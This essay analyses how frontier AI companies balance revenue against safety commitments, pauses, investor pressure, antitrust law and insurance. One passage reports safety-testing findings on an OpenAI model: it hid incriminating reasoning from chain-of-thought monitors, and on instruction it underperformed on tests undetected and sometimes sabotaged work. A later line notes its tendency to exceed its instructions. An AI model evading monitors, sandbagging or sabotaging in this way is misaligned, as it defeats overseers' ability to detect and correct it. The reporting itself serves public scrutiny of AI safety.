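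Microsoft's MAI Cyber 2 Flash is specialised, but in cybersecurity, which is a dangerous field. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) claims that it beat GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity, on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. If Microsoft tested the public version of Astra, which restricted risky requests, the result would make Microsoft's model look better than it was. The announcement also told customers that low prices would let them "run agents 24-7". An agent that runs continuously can still have strict limits, but it is not an obvious example of restricted autonomy.

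In late November Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He did not name anyone, but Suleyman had written in June that AI systems "must remain tools". Amodei is a competitor, and his complaint is a little too harsh on Microsoft, which started a medical model and restricted its cybersecurity model. Otherwise, Microsoft mostly built what a large software company would probably have built anyway to save money and depend less on OpenAI.

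### A narrow product can run on a general model

A company usually makes a specialised language product by pretraining a general model and then training it further on one kind of work. This further training does not necessarily remove what the model learned earlier, so a medical assistant may still contain a lot of information about hacking.

Product labels can be loose. Microsoft offers customers a coding product and an office product that share an underlying model. InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) reports that Microsoft built its office assistant, MAI Work Flash, on a coding model, MAI Code 2 Flash. The assistant helps with Excel formulas, Word documents and discussions in Teams.

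A company can cut products and still speed up its research. Suppose Calder, the invented company with 60,000 chips in research and 40,000 serving customers, closes a video app that uses 8,000 chips. It moves 5,000 of them to its coding product and 3,000 to research. Calder now sells one fewer product, but its research computing has grown by 5 percent.

Some systems are narrow from the start, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. If a company moved most of its training from general models to systems like AlphaFold, its research would become narrower. But DeepMind develops AlphaFold alongside Gemini, its general-purpose model, so the fact that a company offers a narrow system is not evidence that it has given up general ones.

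### How much did safety contribute?

None of these companies is known to have changed its products because of a test or incident that pointed to mass harm, apart from restricting who could use particular models. The other four tests give more varied results.

| Case | Sense of "narrower" | Effect on the company | Did others do the same? | Where resources went | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
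| Meta, Google and OpenAI, 2025 | None; less exploratory research | Faster product launches | Yes, all three | At Meta, the Llama group | Little beyond staff accounts |
| Character.AI | Single field of use | Lower training costs | No frontier company did | Its founders went to Google | Its change of strategy |
| Anthropic | Fewer product lines | Much higher revenue | OpenAI followed in 2026 | Stronger general models | Revenue |
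| OpenAI, 2026 | Fewer product lines | Lost the Disney deal, saved chips | Anthropic was already focused | Coding and automated research | The closures, but not the use of chips |
| Microsoft | Single field of use, for some products | Cheaper models | Others still led with general models | Both specialised and general models | The products, but not its training plans |

Anthropic is the best example of a company that may have narrowed its products partly because of safety. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and they needed a way to pay for their research. They quite plausibly preferred customers who would reward them for reliability, and this may later have made it easier to delay a model. Founders who didn't care about safety might have spent the early years competing for ChatGPT's users instead.

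That is moderately good evidence that Anthropic's values influenced whom it sold to. It is weak evidence that fear of catastrophe narrowed its products, because the same choice made commercial sense and Anthropic used the revenue to build stronger general models. Suleyman expresses that fear much more clearly in his essay, but Microsoft's products only partly fit what he wrote. At OpenAI, safety probably counted against Sora and the erotic chatbot, though the concern in both cases was ordinary product harm.

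Amodei told Chang that Anthropic had cut off access to its models in China, which cost the company several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of its revenue. The decision restricted who could use Claude but didn't make the model narrower. His motive may have been fear of a rival country as much as fear of what Claude could do, since he has said that China taking the lead in AI would be very bad for America and for democracy.

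## Do written safety policies hold when they cost revenue?

Companies write safety frameworks partly to decide what to do about a dangerous model before they have one to sell. Anthropic (2026) built its policy on if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic hoped that people in a hurry to launch a model would then have to finish the safety work first.

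At OpenAI the process starts with automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. The results go to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, who decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Before deciding, they can ask for slower checks, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. They then judge whether the planned safeguards reduce the danger enough. OpenAI's top managers can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

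A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before selling it. A model reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to sell the model. These decisions depend on judgement, and OpenAI doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree with them.

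### OpenAI's first Critical model

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard in 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

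GPT-6 Astra was the first to get that far. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which Astra attacked 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

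After OpenAI's August warning about Astra, Axios reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra, but some training and testing continued under stricter controls. On 1 September it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. So OpenAI never publicly described Astra as both Critical and inadequately protected, the situation in which the framework would most clearly have required a halt.

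This wasn't an obvious breach. OpenAI started work on safeguards before it formally rated Astra, as the framework says it should, and its September post explained which dangers the safeguards had to cover. But it didn't update the framework before rating the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 version.

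OpenAI's safeguards had improved a great deal. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one in twelve. If an attacker made ten unrelated attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one would work is 59 percent:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also need to get past OpenAI's classifiers and its checks on suspicious accounts. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted decoy security systems nearby. Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

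OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Two days after judging the safeguards sufficient, the company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

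The framework already required OpenAI's case for releasing a Critical model to hold up even if the model could undermine its safeguards. OpenAI argued that Astra did these things mainly when told to, and broke security rules less often than Sol when left alone. That's a reasonable argument, but OpenAI was judging it while preparing to sell the model.

OpenAI released Astra to customers in stages, starting with selected organisations. On 27 October it released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users at once. Terra cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a tenth of Astra's price, and OpenAI suggested using it to copy invoices into accounting software. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra.

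In Astra's case, the framework probably lost OpenAI a few weeks of sales and required a good deal of computing power for monitoring. It did not stop OpenAI from selling a model rated Critical, the framework's highest danger level, and within eight weeks such a model was a cheap office product. This is how the framework is supposed to operate if the safeguards work, but if they don't, the Critical label will have done little to protect anyone.

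### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic said its first policy, in September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic has revised the policy many times since, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026 alone.

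| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three; still no training or release without adequate safeguards |
| May 2025 | The security standard for its strongest models no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | The general promise to pause is gone |
| April 2026 | Anthropic may consider a pause even when the policy does not require one |
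| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see complete risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these changes made the policy more practical. Anthropic said testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The timing of the May 2025 change is more awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first applied the standard. It argued that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and much less from a few employees who might steal the model.

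Anthropic gave several reasons for the February 2026 change. It had expected capability thresholds to be clear, but when its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, this did not prove that they could help anyone build a weapon. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the result was ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends the company has a stronger model. Anthropic also said that governments had become more interested in competing than in safety, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it would eventually need. RAND, an American research organisation, says that a standard of security that could stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

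Anthropic's main reason was competition. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on strong models. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The remaining promises depend on what competitors do. The two that can require a delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or have helped double the pace of AI progress.

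- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is safe, it will delay as needed until it matches them.
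- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will try to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

The policy therefore requires no delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a delay would cost Anthropic most. This has some logic, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a company can sustain a slower pace by promising to hold back as long as its rival does, and Anthropic's second promise is similar. But that promise applies only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

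According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would "much interfere with business plans". Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar commitment, but some outsiders say its employees had described the policy to them as binding.

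*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It did weaken its promises about future models. Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for safeguards that need a government's help, because a company that promised to pause until it had them would have to close if that help never came. The reasoning is less persuasive for measures that are only expensive, since Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for those.

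### If a rival goes first

OpenAI loosened its safety rules in April 2025. Its earlier framework barred the release of any model rated above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The new one dropped the low and medium levels, and OpenAI can sell a model rated "high" risk if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

It also added a clause about competitors. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

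OpenAI's reason was that a competitor's unsafe model raises the danger for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. This is true when the two models can do the same harm, because an attacker who can already use an unguarded model gains little from a second one. But the clause sets no minimum, so if the other company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can have very few and still be more protective.

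Experts disagreed about the revision. Fortune reports that some praised OpenAI for publishing its rules voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post, concluded that the revised framework "isn't much of a commitment" and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. OpenAI was working that out sixteen months later, while Astra was in training.

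When OpenAI released Astra, it argued that its own safeguards were sufficient and did not cite the clause. OpenAI had little opportunity to use the clause, because Astra was the first model it had rated Critical. The clause is more likely to matter when OpenAI is behind its competitors.

### Pauses that no rule required

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in 2026, after each had made its written promises easier to meet. Most of those pauses were not triggered by a capability threshold. OpenAI stopped its RL training after the Hugging Face break-in, and the hacking threshold explains only the extra restrictions on Astra.

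Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But by the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed a pause in its riskier training exercises. Sam Altman described OpenAI's decision as an old commitment, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

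These decisions are better evidence of fear than a pause forced by a rule, because managers who only wanted to comply could have carried on. They also suggest that dropping a promise did not remove the motive behind it. But a company that pauses at its own discretion decides what to stop, for how long and whether the work done in the meantime is good enough, and every pause that has ended did so because the company was satisfied.

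Anthropic's November delay looks a lot like what its 2023 promise required, since the company put off training to improve its safeguards first. But if a competitor took a clear lead in December, Anthropic could start training early, because its current policy lets it stop waiting once its lead is gone. Under its 2023 policy, it would have had to rewrite the policy first. The delay lasts until at least January, so Anthropic may still have to decide whether to keep waiting.

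By November, OpenAI was describing restraint as normal procedure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and reviews a model before each new stage of development. It admits that this slows releases. One example it gives is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back while already selling a Critical model. The decision to hold Astra back is easier to explain by the model's tendency to exceed its instructions than by any threshold in the 2025 framework.

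Neither company's policy sets a minimum budget for safety. Anthropic's requires a designated officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" but does not define "sufficient". According to Eastern Eye, which cites Reuters, Anthropic told investors that safety took about 6 percent of its AI research computing in one sample week in July. That week came before the autumn staff moves and may not be typical. OpenAI did name a figure in 2023, the 20 percent it promised to its Superalignment team, so outsiders could at least see that the company had fallen short.

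### Scores and grades

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and protect their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half.

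The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Strong security is expensive and customers rarely see it, so a company short of money would be expected to economise there. However, a company that protected its weights could still score zero if it said nothing about its security, and it has some reason not to describe it. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little the public could check than of what the companies did.

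In the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades companies on matters such as how they assess risk, what harm their current products do and whether they have a plan for controlling much stronger systems. Anthropic got a C+ in the July 2026 edition, the same grade as in the summer of 2025, before it dropped its promise to pause. Either the panel gave that promise little weight or Anthropic made up for dropping it by doing better in other areas.

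Neither exercise separates promises that cost revenue from those that cost little to keep. A company could score well by publishing reports and running a bug bounty, then abandon the one commitment that would delay a product.

### How much do outside evaluators see?

If outside evaluators had the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, they could check things that no published policy can prove, such as whether a training run has stopped. Thezvi does not attribute the companies' failure to give them full access to bad faith, because even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets, and protecting those from a visitor is expensive and annoying.

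METR's evaluators learned a lot from their work at Anthropic, but Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence out of the published report, so the public had to rely largely on METR's word.

METR's findings are also relevant to Anthropic's own threshold. Under the July policy, a model can count as highly capable if AI progress runs at twice its fastest earlier sustained pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and is likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if companies had been increasing their models' effective computing power ninefold each year, twice the pace would mean an 81-fold increase each year. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI assistance explained most of the change.

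That puts Anthropic close to the threshold and possibly over it. Some of METR's other methods gave much lower estimates, and its baseline period may already have included some help from AI. Anthropic updated its policy again in August. Crossing the threshold would trigger the company's promise to delay while in the lead. It would also require an outside review whenever Anthropic removed important information from a public risk report. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the company has crossed it.

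An organisation that carries out those reviews cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its staff cannot be relatives or partners of anyone there. It receives all or nearly all of the private report and can publish its disagreements, though not confidential details. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a review that covers whether it followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were wise.

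On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a broader, voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic already had much of what it calls for, so companies that had done less would have to change more to comply. Voluntary audits are also hardest to trust at those companies. Thezvi doubts that anyone could design a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game.

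### What the law requires

California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A developer that ignores its framework can face a penalty, which was not true when Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

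The California law largely lets each company decide what its framework contains, and it sets no level of ability at which training must stop. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Both companies have also written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its older framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently, describes the company's own approach and can go beyond the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California alongside its scaling policy. Thezvi sees this as one submission for the law and another "for real". An innocent explanation is that a company might hesitate to promise more than the law requires if it could be fined for every missed target. But having separate documents probably also lets Anthropic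 drop the most costly promises in its voluntary policy without breaking California's law.

Hours after Amodei published his proposals for legislation, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits for every developer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to prove it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of ability. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. It said its own pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

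A model that reached the first limit would be tested on whether people can still monitor it. That could be a problem for OpenAI, which had found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. To decide when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its own scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

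## How do investors, customers and rivals treat a company that slows down?

When an AI company slows down, shareholders can sell, customers can buy another model, and competitors can overtake it. Anthropic had to disclose these risks in its October 2026 stock-market filing, where it had more legal reason to be frank than in an essay.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Safety work also competes with chips and expensive staff for the company's limited funds. Yet Anthropic said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Both statements could be true if customers like a company's reputation for safety but won't pay for each precaution behind it.

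Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also explained why delays are expensive. The company said that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires releasing them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence".

Anthropic told investors in a filing that it needs AI to build better AI. Thezvi reads this as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, "including our safety research". But the filing also warns, in a passage Nolan quotes, that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to the filing as quoted by CBS News.

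In its amended filing, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI. Meeting that definition could trigger Anthropic's promise to delay development, but the promise applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic did not offer investors a general slowdown. Thezvi interprets its position as letting in outside evaluators on its own, but slowing down further only if the whole industry does. The filing disclosed the pretraining delay but described it only as a precaution against theft. Investors may find that easier to accept than a slowdown for its own sake.

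Shareholders also have a financial reason to prefer rules that apply to every AI company. Anthropic warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News. If Anthropic slows down alone, its shareholders pay for the delay and could still lose money if a careless competitor causes such an incident.

The risk of extinction should have little effect on which investment looks better, because an investor can't escape it by buying something else. Thezvi points out that if Anthropic killed everyone, its shares and its bonds would perform identically. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to scale.

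### Who can overrule shareholders?

Public shareholders could not stop Anthropic from slowing down. They can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together only 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 percent and belongs to an entity made up of the seven founders, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that the founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four can outvote everyone else.

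The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. It is meant to have five independent trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It gets no share of the company's profits. Thezvi considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and says that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

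The board's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power also exempts Anthropic from some stock-exchange rules on independence. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

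Anthropic warned that its structure may lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In June, Axios had suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public could make some investors pay less for the shares. Anthropic still raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

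But shareholders who want more caution can't outvote the founders either. The founders have a great deal of money at stake. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares, counting some stock options, worth up to $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their stakes to charity, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it. A low share price would matter even to founders with no interest in money, because Anthropic would find it harder to pay for chips and attract staff with shares.

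### A 16 percent rise on the day of a delay

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher at $106.45, according to WPXI. Some reports of a smaller rise came out before the market closed, such as finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026), which gave a gain of 7.83 percent late that morning in New York.

Investors had reasons to buy Anthropic's shares besides the caution they seemed to be rewarding. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, also mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement on encryption.

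The company's value rose by about $190 billion that day, more than five times its revenue over the twelve months to September. Postponing one training run by six weeks seems unlikely to be worth that much. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) suggests that investors may have thought a cautious company would have less trouble with regulators, but acknowledges that outsiders can't tell which factor mattered most.

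In its filing, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so anyone who had bought shares since the listing on 19 November could already have known about it. Amodei's essay added the restart date, the work on alignment and the 14-day rule.

The share price had also been swinging sharply without any announcement from Amodei. It rose 24 percent between its low on 25 November and the close on 27 November. Few shares were available to trade, which increases the effect of forced buying by index funds on the price. Raising $81 billion at the offering price of $83 meant selling about 976 million shares, and 377 million changed hands on 30 November. Some early shareholders can sell from 15 December, which could put another 303 million shares on the market.

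Investors reacted very differently in September, when AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. An industry-wide slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres, whereas Anthropic was delaying one training run and still had to pay for its computing. Existing shareholders also thought slower releases would not soon hurt earnings, because demand for current models was strong (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*).

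Investors can push a company toward revenue even if they don't fear a catastrophe. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, a Reuters report republished by The Standard, cites people familiar with Anthropic's thinking. They said in September that the company was weighing new models against profitability, partly because rising interest rates had made investors more concerned about when it would make a profit. If Anthropic had spent less on its next model that month, higher interest rates could have been the reason.

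### Do safety rules drive customers away?

Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract. If a safety rule led one of them to leave, Anthropic could quickly lose a lot of revenue.

Data retention is the rule most likely to cause such a problem. A company that keeps its customers' requests and the model's answers for a while can check them for misuse, such as an attack split into innocent-looking steps. But a law firm or hospital may have a duty not to leave confidential material with anyone else.

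Anthropic discusses data retention for its Fable model in the filing. Thezvi lists data retention among the company's troubles in the third quarter, when revenue grew 45 percent, down from 145 percent in the second. He also mentions that people disliked several versions of Opus, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that customers may use less AI in the summer. Retention rules probably reduced Fable's sales, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

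Losing a Fable sale doesn't always mean losing the customer. A hospital that can't use Fable could buy Opus instead, and Anthropic would then lose only the difference in what it earns from the two. In September Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses company, and Fable for about 8 percent. Some of that gap could come from retention rules, and some from Astra being new and very good. Anthropic could better estimate the effect of these rules by comparing Fable's sales to customers who forbid retention with its sales to similar customers who allow it.

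OpenAI won customers soon after its summer pause. Within weeks of Astra's launch, users of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

Customers choose between the models available now, so a training pause may not reduce a company's sales until its next model is late. If Anthropic's November delay reduces its sales, the drop will probably come well into 2027.

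Anthropic's largest public dispute with a customer was over its refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company told investors it might suffer "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also feared that other customers would delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

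That dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue for a principle. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so out of fear of catastrophe, because surveillance can be a grave abuse without causing the kind of mass harm that safety frameworks cover.

### Rivals mostly held course

No rival has said it sped up because OpenAI paused. Anthropic disclosed its own pause in August, while Google and Meta did not announce any.

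Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's second pause, two days after the incident that led to it. OpenAI's trouble can't have been the original reason for the release, because Anthropic had already been considering a new model to counter Astra. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that its call for a slower pace concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, and that Opus 5.5 was not one of them. This position let Anthropic keep competing in September and is consistent with postponing the next model's training in November.

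A company that pauses can lose its lead even if its rivals don't speed up. Google released several Gemini models that autumn while OpenAI had no new Astra to sell. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believed this would find it very hard to justify falling behind out of caution, though Amodei makes the point more mildly in his own essay.

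Many employees at competing companies want all the companies to slow down together. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which already had more than 1,100 signatures in July, was addressed to the US government and did not call for any employer to stop alone. Employees gave up little by signing, so the petition is better evidence of what they fear than of what they would sacrifice.

Employees can affect what a company decides, because skilled researchers are hard to replace and can move to a competitor. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. If more of his colleagues felt the same way, slowing down could help Anthropic keep them. But a long pause might drive away researchers who want to work on the strongest models.

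### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Employees may ask the government for a common limit, but their employers cannot simply agree on one themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering whether it had good effects. Courts might examine an agreement to delay training more carefully, since it is not an ordinary limit on sales, but the companies could not count on that.

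AI companies that made a pact to slow down may not be able to defend it by saying that racing is dangerous. Engineers made a rather similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), when they defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and courts could not excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition itself was dangerous.

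The law allows one company to pause and another to follow independently. But a court can infer an agreement from conduct and public remarks, and the four consumers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google hope one will. Matching each other's restraint is the strategy that works in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but if executives discussed doing so, their plan could look very much like an illegal agreement. An outside evaluator who told one company about another's training schedule might increase the legal risk.

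American law protects joint petitions to the government, so companies can together ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop customers from suing, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. A company that fears a catastrophe therefore has a legal reason to lobby for a slowdown rather than arrange one with its rivals.

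### Would compulsory insurance help?

Compulsory insurance could give a company a financial reason to care about harm too large for it to pay for, because the company would have to pay premiums for that risk every year, before anything went wrong. If an insurer charged less to companies with better safeguards, or refused to cover a dangerous training run, slowing down could save money.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $240 billion of harm. The expected loss is $240 million a year, so an insurer covering all of it would charge at least that much. A safeguard that halved that chance would cut the premium by $120 million, so a company would willingly pay $50 million a year for it.

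If insurers will cover only the first $10 billion of harm, the premium falls to about $10 million. The safeguard then saves the company only $5 million in premiums, so the company no longer has a good financial reason to buy it. The other $230 billion of harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

Anthropic's filing suggests that the second case is more realistic. The company doubted insurers' capacity and questioned whether they had the "expertise to underwrite insurance" for a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers usually set prices from long records of past claims, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. One flaw in a widely used model could also harm thousands of customers at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently of one another.

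Insurance could make a company less careful. If the insurer covered the first $10 billion of any loss and charged $10 million however careful the company was, the company would save nothing by reducing the danger. To avoid this, insurers would need to inspect the company's models and security, but the secrecy that has limited outside evaluators would limit them too.

Lawmakers could require AI companies to share large losses, which would give each company a reason to watch the others. American nuclear plant operators must share the cost of accidents that exceed their private insurance, though the law caps how much they owe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making a company pay extra damages after a smaller accident if the same behaviour could have caused an uninsurable disaster. Courts could order this while the company still had money to pay, but judges would have to estimate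 how close an incident like the Hugging Face break-in had come to catastrophe. Neither scheme could make companies pay after human extinction.

### Calls to slow down as self-interest

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It was leading the market at the time, and Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up. Expensive testing rules could also protect a rich company from start-ups that can't afford the tests. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the September warnings might be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares.

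According to the article in Mint, Anthropic's leaders have worried about losing control of AI for years and seem sincere. But sincere people can also benefit from what they propose, so the cost of their proposals to Anthropic is a better test than their sincerity.

AI shares fell after the September essay, so it was a poor way to promote a share sale. Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, though Yeni Şafak attributes this mainly to slower growth and falling prices. Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead that month either, as Astra was taking business from it. A company that is losing ground might also welcome a pause, which could give it time to catch up. If self-interest can explain a call for restraint from either a leader or a follower, we can infer little about the motive from the call alone.

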